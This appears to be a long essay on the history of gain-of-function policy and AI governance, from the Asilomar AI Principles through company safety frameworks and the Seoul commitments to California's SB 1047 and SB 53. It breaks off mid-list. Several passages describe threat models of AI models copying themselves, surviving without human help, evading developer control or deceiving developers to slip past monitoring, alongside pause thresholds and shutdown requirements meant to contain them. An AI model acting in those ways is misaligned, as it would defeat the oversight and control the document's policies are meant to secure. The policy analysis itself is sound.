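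In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, disclosed that its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax and that one of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with a dangerous strain. That October the White House suspended new federal funding for gain-of-function research (experiments to give an organism new or greater abilities) that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious. It also asked privately funded scientists to pause such work voluntarily. The accidents prompted these measures, though neither had involved gain-of-function experiments. The new pause was stronger than the one in 2012 because it covered more viruses and put grants at stake.

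Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, concede that the suspension and the accidents make it look as if scientists cannot regulate themselves. They answer that the NIH Guidelines prove otherwise, and credit the researchers' willingness to pause and to talk openly with outsiders. Both mattered in 1975, but the influenza researchers also paused, and by 2014 they no longer controlled the decision. The Guidelines also benefited from reassuring early tests, whereas scientists still disagree about how dangerous and how valuable gain-of-function research is.

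NIH lifted the suspension in December 2017, when HHS began reviewing the riskiest proposals case by case before funding them. After the COVID-19 pandemic, and a bitter argument over whether it had started with a laboratory accident, the Biden administration wrote a wider policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. President Trump signed his order on biological research the day before, instructing officials to replace this policy too, and NIH began to identify projects to suspend or end. In September, the magazine Reason (2025) noted that the deadline for new rules had passed without any being issued.

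A US government policy released on 28 July 2026 bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and restricts some research with foreign partners. Earlier policies applied to a short list of pathogens, but whether this one applies depends on the possible consequences of an experiment (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). Universities must also certify, monitor and report on risky work, according to Baer (2026, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*). The director of NIH calls the policy the first explicit prohibition (NIH, 2026, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). The 2014 suspension also cut off funding, but only temporarily, while officials worked out a review process.

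Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) fear that the ban will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. A later president could also easily replace it by executive order, as Trump replaced Biden's policy. A July 2026 Congressional Research Service report, summarised by Legis1 (2026), found no single federal statute enforcing biosafety beyond the programme that controls listed pathogens and toxins. A privately funded laboratory working on anything outside that list is therefore in much the same position as a drug company was in 1976.

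## The Asilomar AI Principles and what became of them, from 2017

In January 2017 AI researchers, company founders, economists, lawyers and philosophers met at Asilomar, where the biologists had agreed on their precautions in 1975. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technology, had invited them to find out whether people in the field shared a view of how AI should develop. They approved 23 principles. Thousands of people have since signed the principles, and California's legislature has endorsed them, but nobody can be fined or sued for ignoring them.

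### Drafting and signatures

The organisers first read reports on AI's benefits and dangers and listed the opinions they found on how to manage the technology. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they condensed this list into draft principles, surveyed the participants before the meeting and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft, added several principles and sometimes wrote rival versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the participants about every version and kept only principles that at least 90% supported.

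The biologists had voted on their statement as a whole, so a scientist who disliked one clause could still support it. In 2017 each principle had to pass separately, which probably favoured wording that few people would object to. It is unclear how many people took part. Gizmodo reported at the time that FLI had gathered "dozens of experts", while Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, put the number at over 1,000, which seems too high for an invitation-only meeting.

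Nearly 2,300 people had signed the principles when Gizmodo reported on them, including 880 AI or robotics researchers. The total later reached 5,720. The signatories include Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Jeff Dean of Google, the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. They signed as individuals, so their signatures did not commit their employers.

Some signatories had reservations. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with principle 19, which warns against assuming any upper limit on what AI will be able to do. But the principle bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists using AI.

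### The text compared with the 1975 statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has three parts. Five principles concern research, including its funding and the relationship between researchers and policymakers. Thirteen concern ethics and values, such as safety, privacy and human control. The last five concern longer-term issues, including catastrophic risks and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

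The 2017 principles contain no levels of risk, no procedures and no list of experiments to defer, so an AI developer could not use them to look up what precautions an experiment required. The 1975 Summary Statement specified for biologists whether an experiment required gloves, an airlock or weakened bacteria.

Most of the principles don't identify who should act, either. Principle 6 begins "AI systems should be safe and secure" but doesn't make anyone responsible for this. Principle 5 comes closest to a commitment as *Silent Revision* defines one, because its subject is the people who build AI: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Almost all the principles use "should". "Must" appears only in the three on personal liberty, catastrophic risks and recursive self-improvement (AI that makes itself more and more capable).

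Neither the 1975 Asilomar statement on recombinant DNA nor the 2017 AI principles named anyone to check compliance. That mattered less in 1975, because NIH could impose the biologists' detailed precautions on its grantees. In 2017, much of the real progress in AI was coming from large companies such as Google and Facebook, as Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, told Gizmodo. To impose the principles on these companies, a government agency would have needed new legal powers and would have had to write the details itself.

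Aguirre thought vagueness was a strength at such an early stage. He said of the principle that AI research should aim at "beneficial intelligence", "We hope people will interpret it in many ways." Others wanted the principles to cover more. Hibbard (2017) objected in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that the two principles on transparency covered only accidents and court decisions, although many actions of advanced AI would be too subtle for the public to notice. Blue and Hogan point out that the privacy principle gives people rights over data they generate but not over data that others collect about them.

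### California's resolutions

In April 2018 Kevin Kiley, a member of the California Assembly, introduced ACR 215, which expressed the legislature's support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI and related public policy. Open States' *ACR 215* (2018) shows that the Assembly adopted it in June and the Senate followed on 30 August by 39 votes to 0. It was a concurrent resolution, a statement by both houses that creates no duties, though it looks like a law because it appears in the year's official volume of statutes as Resolution Chapter 206. In *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the Future of Life Institute called it "legislation" but acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

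That same year California did pass a binding law resembling principle 12, the California Consumer Privacy Act, which lets people find out what data a business holds about them and have it deleted. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the law to two Californians who began campaigning for a public vote on privacy after someone used their tax filings to impersonate them. The legislature passed the Act to settle the matter without a vote, and Asilomar played no part in this history.

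Assembly member Josh Hoover introduced a second resolution, ACR 96, in June 2023. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96* (2023) calls it "virtually identical" to the first and records that no organisation had registered support or opposition. The Assembly passed it 74–0 on 14 August, as part of a list of uncontroversial measures. Nine days later the Senate sent it to its Judiciary Committee.

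ACR 96 failed, as CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) reports, although AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024. The legislative history in Open States' *ACR 96* (2023), which draws on the legislature's website, ends with the referral to the committee. Open States includes a final version of the text for ACR 215 but not for ACR 96. The California Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) also shows that the Assembly was in its final recess on 30 November 2024, a Saturday. AGORA's date is probably the end of the two-year session, when unfinished measures lapse.

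AJR 6, another resolution from 2023, quoted principle 20, that society should plan for advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources", and said that this was not happening. It urged the federal government to halt the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its text largely copied an open letter that FLI had published that March. The resolution never got past its first committee, even though it would only have been a request (CalMatters, 2023).

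The principles also appear in *AB 316* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on lawsuits over harm caused by AI. The bill, which became law that October, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The committee's staff cited the principles and ACR 215 as background but did not present the bill as a way of carrying out the principles, which they described as "aspirational rather than prescriptive". They also quoted a "key admonition" about catastrophic risks in words that the principles do not contain, though principle 21 makes a similar point.

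### The OECD principles and the EU expert guidelines

By 2019 many organisations had published principles for AI. *From What to How* (2019) counts more than 70 such documents in three years, and *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) compares the Asilomar text with about twenty others, including lists from Microsoft, Google and DeepMind. So many of them included safety, transparency and human control that a later law resembling the Asilomar principles could have been based on any of them or on none.

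Two of these texts did influence law. The first came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), then a group of 36 mostly wealthy countries, which adopted principles on AI in May 2019. A month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, agreed on a set derived from them. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) notes that the G20 version was not binding either.

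Legislators copied the definition of AI from the OECD text. As revised in 2023, it describes a machine-based system that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate outputs that can affect its surroundings. California put almost the same words into law in 2024, and the committee analysis of AB 316 quotes them as existing law. The EU's AI Act also uses nearly the same definition. The wording is close enough to show that these laws drew on the OECD's, but a definition only determines which systems a law covers. The OECD's broader principles on safety and accountability resemble duties in later laws, as the Asilomar principles do.

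The second text came from a group of experts that the European Commission appointed in June 2018. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the Commission asked the group for ethics guidelines and policy recommendations. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group published draft guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and completed them in April 2019. The final guidelines set seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness and transparency.

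The AI Act of 2024 cites the guidelines and lists all seven requirements in one of its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. Several became legal duties for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that selects job applicants. Others, such as protecting the environment, remained mostly a matter for voluntary codes.

The guidelines have a weak, indirect link to Asilomar. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) condensed six earlier sets of principles, including Asilomar's, into five principles. The European Commission's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* used the same five. Floridi and a co-author, Francesca Rossi of IBM, were members of the expert group, and Rossi had also signed the Asilomar principles. AI4People, the organisation behind the 2018 paper, claims that its framework "underpins" the process that led to the AI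 Act. That overstates the framework's influence, since the group's final guidelines had only four of the five principles and the Act cites only the guidelines. Asilomar, as one of the framework's six sources, had even less influence on the Act.

### Five principles and the nearest later law

The table shows how each principle is connected to the law that most resembles it.

| Asilomar principle | Nearest later legal text | Connection |
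|---|---|---|
| Safety (6): safe and secure throughout a system's operational lifetime | AI Act: high-risk systems must be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle | From the EU guidelines; Asilomar is a distant source at most |
| Failure transparency (7): people can find out why a system caused harm | AI Act: high-risk systems must record events automatically | The same |
| Human control (16): humans choose how and whether to delegate decisions | AI Act: people must be able to oversee high-risk systems | The same |
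| AI arms race (18): avoid one in lethal autonomous weapons | None; the AI Act does not apply to military systems | None |
| Recursive self-improvement (22): strict safety and control measures | AI Act: developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce severe risks | Similarity only |

Even where the principles and the Act cover the same subject, the duties often differ. Under Principle 7, people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. The Act's automatic records can show what a system did and when, but they may not explain why a neural network produced a particular output. Principle 16 is about whether to hand a decision to a machine, whereas the Act mainly regulates what happens afterwards, by requiring that a person can override the system or switch it off.

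The weapons principle has no binding counterpart. In September 2026, at a New York forum co-sponsored by FLI, ministers and UN officials called on governments to begin negotiations that November on an autonomous weapons treaty.

Principle 22 has the strongest wording of the five. The nearest legal text is a recital of the AI Act, which lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the possible dangers. The G7's 2023 voluntary code of conduct for AI developers is a likelier source for the recital than the principle, because its wording is nearly the same. As Lawfare notes, the code called for evaluating the risks of "self-replicating" models. California's SB 53 covers a related danger, a model that evades its developer's control, and some members of Congress now want to ban AI that improves AI.

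### Regulation or agenda

The principles failed as regulation. Gizmodo pointed out in 2017 that they included no way to enforce or update them and did not call for government oversight. Blue and Hogan think the process was flawed from the start, because people with a financial interest in AI wrote the principles and the public had no part in it. They quote Paul Berg's 2008 warning that scientists from publicly funded institutions should work with the public on regulation early, because it would be "too late" once corporate scientists dominated a field.

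Some critics go further and argue that companies use ethics principles in general to forestall regulation. There is little evidence that the Asilomar principles had this effect. California passed its privacy law in the same year it endorsed them, and FLI later campaigned for binding rules.

The organisers hoped only that the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion" and "aspirational goals", according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). By that standard the principles did fairly well, since campaigners, scholars and legislators all used them. Blue and Hogan agree that the principles helped set the agenda for later ones, but they think it was a bad agenda because it drew attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, such as surveillance and discrimination. The longer-term principles look less speculative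 now that legislators are debating self-improving AI, though this does not answer the complaint about existing harms.

Vagueness alone doesn't explain why the principles never became law, because the OECD and EU texts were also general. Governments had negotiated the OECD text themselves, and the Commission, which appointed the expert group, could also propose legislation, whereas FLI could only ask others to adopt its principles. When California passed SB 53 in 2025, Senator Wiener's office credited the companies' pledges, although the legislature had endorsed the Asilomar principles seven years earlier.

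FLI has since taken a stricter position on superintelligence. Principle 23 allowed developers to build it if they served widely shared ideals and all of humanity. In 2025, FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 106,000 people have signed the statement, which is voluntary, like the principles.

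In April 2026 more than 100 experts met at Asilomar again to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (2026), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, uses "must" from its first principle, but its stated aim is again to "set an agenda".

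## Company safety pledges and the first attempts at law, 2023–2024

In 2023 AI companies began to promise specific safety measures as well as general principles. Anthropic published the first company safety framework that September, two months after the White House pledges. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise to hold back any model whose risks they could not control. Meanwhile, President Biden and the California legislature each tried to make some of these measures compulsory. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, and California's governor vetoed the legislature's bill.

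### Who wrote the promises

At Asilomar in 1975, scientists drafted the rules and other scientists voted on them, whereas the AI texts came from exchanges among company researchers, outside specialists and government officials. ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, promoted the idea behind the safety frameworks. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits much of that idea to Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. Anthropic consulted ARC Evals while writing its framework, and Google thanked the group for its expertise. Google also names the eight people who developed its framework, including the safety researcher Rohin Shah, and the executives who oversaw them, including two of DeepMind's founders.

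Governments had more influence over the joint pledges. White House officials obtained the July 2023 pledges, and the British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments. The Seoul text probably came out of weeks of negotiation with the companies, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

The term "scientist-written" therefore fits the company frameworks fairly well, but not the pledges to governments. Even the frameworks needed approval from executives whose companies would bear the cost of any pause. The biologists who wrote the 1975 rules also had a stake in them, but few were competing for customers.

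METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not want company policies to replace law. It hoped that companies would try out tests and procedures that regulators could later adopt. In October 2023 it rewrote the passage on this point because some readers worried that METR was presenting the policies as a good substitute for regulation.

### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The table lists the eight commitments and the 16 companies' average score on each, from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

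| Commitment | Main details | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Company staff and outside experts attack major new models to find dangers, including help with weapons or hacking, self-copying and bias | 35% |
| Sharing information | Join a forum for exchanging safety standards and warnings with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Protecting unreleased weights | Limit access to staff who need it, store the weights securely and watch for insider threats | 17% or 23% |
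| Rewarding reports of flaws | Offer outsiders bounties, contests or prizes | 34% |
| Marking AI-made sound and images | Add watermarks or records of origin, and provide tools for checking them | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish each significant new model's abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Study bias and privacy, and protect children | 55% |
| Using AI on major problems | Support work on climate change, cancer and cyber threats, and public education | 35% |

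According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already released. This exempted GPT-4 and Claude 2, two of the best models of the day. A company that trailed the leaders could also have kept releasing new models without taking on any of these duties. The companies that signed in September accepted a broader version, which covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

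The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The White House called the pledges "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Neither side presented them as a way to forestall legislation.

### How well the companies kept them

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the White House text. For each company, they looked for evidence in documents the company had published by the end of 2024, and ignored press reports and leaks. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

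OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53%. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Both groups had had more than 15 months to act, so the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some companies scored well by promising what they were already doing. The study did not measure whether the pledges changed companies' behaviour.

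The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because it lists the software company Palantir among those that scored zero but gives it full marks in a table. Either figure is the lowest average for any of the eight commitments. Some of the low scores may reflect secrecy, since a company can weaken its defences by describing them in detail. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a zero on any other means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not necessarily that the company broke its promise. Lack of public evidence is harder to excuse for the commitment to reward people who report flaws, because rewards attract reports only if outsiders know about them.

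The score for marking sound and images is high partly because half the companies made no models that produce such content and received the points automatically. The other half averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

The vague White House text also made it easy for companies to score points, because it set no standard for how much protection or red-teaming would be enough. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

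### Capability thresholds and the first halting commitment

The company safety frameworks were more precise. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards in place. A halting commitment is a promise to stop developing a model that has reached the threshold, or not to release it, until the safeguards are ready.

Anthropic (2023) based its framework loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous organisms, a four-step scale much like the P1 to P4 of the 1976 NIH Guidelines. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) began with ASL-1, for models that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human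 help. The company promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. It was writing rules for systems that did not yet exist, while biologists had been able to assign their highest levels to known pathogens.

Anthropic then committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them "outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures for their level. It used "scaling" to mean making its models more capable, through either more computation or better methods.

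The threshold for self-copying shows how the commitment was supposed to work:

1. Anthropic tests a model every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computation. It does this even in the middle of training.
2. The model attempts a set of tasks that it would need to master in order to gather resources and keep itself running. If it succeeds at 50% of them overall, it has reached the ASL-3 threshold.
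3. If the ASL-3 security measures are ready, Anthropic activates them and continues training.
4. If they are not ready, Anthropic pauses training and investigates whether the test was too cautious. If it was, the company writes a better test and updates its policy, with the board's approval, before continuing.
5. If the danger is real, training stays paused until the security is in place. Criminals and terrorists must be unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights, and a state must be unable to do so without significant expense.
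6. If the model has already gone well past the threshold, Anthropic locks down the weights at once and its leaders consider deleting them.

Anthropic designed the tests with a safety margin, so that a model would need about six times more effective compute to get from the warning sign to the danger. If a model fell just short of the warning sign at one test, its effective compute could therefore grow fourfold before the next test without the model reaching the danger.

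Anthropic's main worry was that somebody might steal an ASL-3 model and use it to develop weapons, or improve it until it could survive on its own. The company did not think the model could escape and survive without such improvements. Releasing the model, or even using it inside the company, would require further safeguards. Experts would have to spend dozens of hours on each subject trying and failing to get seriously dangerous help from it.

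Anthropic's policy made the board responsible for approving changes, and a designated employee would report to the board every quarter on whether the company was complying. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but no regulator or court had the power to order one.

METR and Anthropic disagreed about what a company should do if its competitors did not stop. METR suggested that a company might continue if it had tried every other way to prevent the danger from its rivals, including lobbying for regulation, and openly admitted that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. It also ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as a reason to lower its standards. Anthropic has since rewritten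 this policy several times.

### The frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI (2023) published its *Preparedness Framework* in December. It rated risks in cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. For example, a model reached "high" on biological weapons if it could help someone with only an introductory university biology course create a known threat. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed in May 2024 with similar thresholds called Critical Capability Levels.

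| Framework | Repeat tests | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | After 4 times more effective compute, and every three months | Pause training or delay release |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | After 2 times more effective compute, or a major breakthrough | No release above "medium" risk; no further development above "high" |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Aims for every 6 times more effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) | Put release or development on hold, "or implement additional protocols" |

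OpenAI applied its limits to the risk that remained after safeguards, so it could still release a model with a very dangerous ability if it could make misuse hard enough, perhaps just by restricting the model to trusted customers. An internal safety group advised on these decisions, but the chief executive or a delegate could decide without it. The board could reverse the decision.

Google made the weakest commitment of the three companies. Its "additional protocols" could include more precise tests, so Google might keep training a model while it worked out how close the model was to being dangerous. Google described the framework as exploratory and aimed to put it into practice by early 2025.

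### The Seoul commitments

The halting commitment became international at Seoul on 21 May 2024. The signatories included Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, as well as the leading American companies. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out eight undertakings:

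- assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release;
- set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable;
- explain how safeguards will keep risks below those thresholds;
- set out what the company will do if a model reaches them;
- keep investing in better assessments and safeguards;
- assign staff and money to carrying out these promises;
- report publicly on progress, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive business information;
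- explain what part outsiders play in checking the company's work.

In the fourth undertaking, companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if, "in the extreme", safeguards could not keep the risks below the thresholds. But each company would choose its own thresholds, so one that set them high enough might never have to stop. Governments and other "trusted actors" were to give advice on the thresholds, but the text did not give anyone a veto.

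The signatories also repeated all eight White House commitments in shortened form. They kept most of the main promises almost word for word, but narrowed the one on red-teaming to "severe and novel threats" and dropped its mention of bias and discrimination.

Each company had to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Many did, though some may have been late. In March, METR (2025) counted nine published policies besides those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and noted similar documents from IBM and Samsung. That makes 14 companies, while the number of signatories had grown to 20 by CSIS's count. The two groups may not match exactly, since a company could publish a framework without signing. Just before the summit, OpenAI (2025) published an account of its compliance that relied largely on its 2023 framework.

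Publishing a document was also the easiest part of the Seoul commitments to check. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, later published a tracker grading the companies on the commitments as a whole. CSIS reports that the group gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

### The executive order and the 10^26 threshold

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which turned part of the White House commitments into a legal duty. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to notify the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They also had to report how they were protecting the model's weights and what their red-teaming had found.

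Biden's order thus strengthened the promise to share information. But it required companies only to report the results of their safety tests. It did not specify which tests they had to run, or require them to stop training if a result was alarming.

The 10^26 figure was to apply only until the Commerce Department chose its own technical criteria. A computation threshold is practical because a company can estimate the computation before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Its weakness is that better methods can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computation. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

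President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Wang and colleagues point out that he did not cancel the companies' voluntary commitments. The pledges therefore remained in place after the binding rule that had built on them was gone. CSIS found that most state bills on frontier AI still used the provisional number as their reference point in 2026, and that EU negotiators had used it as a benchmark when they wrote their own rules.

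### California's SB 1047

Senator Wiener's SB 1047, a forerunner of SB 53, went much further. ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reports that Wiener called it a "commonsense measure" to codify promises that large AI companies had already made. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) opens with a letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies warn of the technology's dangers.

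The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million of computing, as well as expensive fine-tuned versions of other models. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The table compares its main duties with the pledges to governments.

| Voluntary clause | SB 1047 | Fate in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Write a safety protocol before training and submit it to the state's Attorney General | Strengthened |
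| Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay too high | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but no equivalent ban on training | Strengthened for release, dropped for development |
| Protect unreleased weights | Have security measures in place before training | Strengthened |
| Share information about dangers | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Strengthened |
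| Mark AI-made sound and images | Nothing | Dropped |
| Research societal risks | Nothing | Dropped |

Some of the bill's requirements were not in the pledges. Before training a model, a developer had to have a way to shut it down promptly and completely, often called a "kill switch". It also had to hire independent auditors and protect employees and contractors who reported dangers. Companies that rented out large amounts of computing power had to check who their customers were. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes an earlier version that would also have created a state body to oversee the developers.

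The Attorney General could have sued for up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2024).

Much of Silicon Valley opposed SB 1047. OpenAI, which had advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, argued that the federal government should make such rules. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio publicly supported the bill. Experts told CSIS that even the EU's strongest supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time. Wiener's description of the bill was only partly right, since it codified several of the companies' promises but added the shutdown requirement and duties for companies that had promised nothing.

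Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained, according to The Decoder, that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. He wanted any law to be based on evidence of how AI was developing and to keep pace with it.

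The objection about size has some merit. As of May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI was tracking only three models above 10^26 operations, although far more models had dangerous abilities by then. But the objection about settings applies less well to the bill, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is dangerous even if its developer sells it for harmless uses.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but he did not argue that the companies' pledges were enough. He wrote in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that "Safety protocols must be adopted", with clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. He then commissioned a report on frontier AI policy from outside experts, who published it in June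 2025.

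## The first binding laws on frontier AI, 2025–2026

The experts whom Governor Newsom commissioned after his veto strongly emphasized transparency and reporting. Senator Wiener already had a new bill, SB 53, before the legislature. A month after the experts published their final report in June 2025, he amended the bill to include their findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed it on 29 September and called it a blueprint for other states, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports. New York adopted a similar law in December and Illinois in July 2026. The EU's rules for the most capable models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026.

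| Law | Developers with the full duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Attorney General |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney General and a new state office |
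| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Same as California | Same as New York | Same as New York | Attorney General |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | At least 10^26 operations | None fixed | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Ministry of Science and ICT |

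### What SB 53 requires

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to any company that trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, so a company can cross the threshold by improving a smaller model. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

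The legislature openly built on the companies' own practice. It found that major developers had already made safety frameworks an "industry best practice", but that some reported too little. The framework that SB 53 requires must therefore describe the company's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of model weights and the risks of using its models internally.

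These duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

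When a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outsiders took part. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

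Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts if the deception happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk.

Employees who work on these risks get special protection if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. A large developer must let them raise concerns anonymously inside the company and must update them monthly on its investigation. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way even without the report. Other employees in California can rely on the state's general whistleblower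 law, as METR explains in its comparison of the frontier AI laws.

SB 53's fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it. The statute also prevents cities and counties from adopting their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, so no Californian city can regulate that risk the way Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated recombinant DNA research in 1977.

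### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California gave up most of the restrictions in SB 1047, the vetoed bill:

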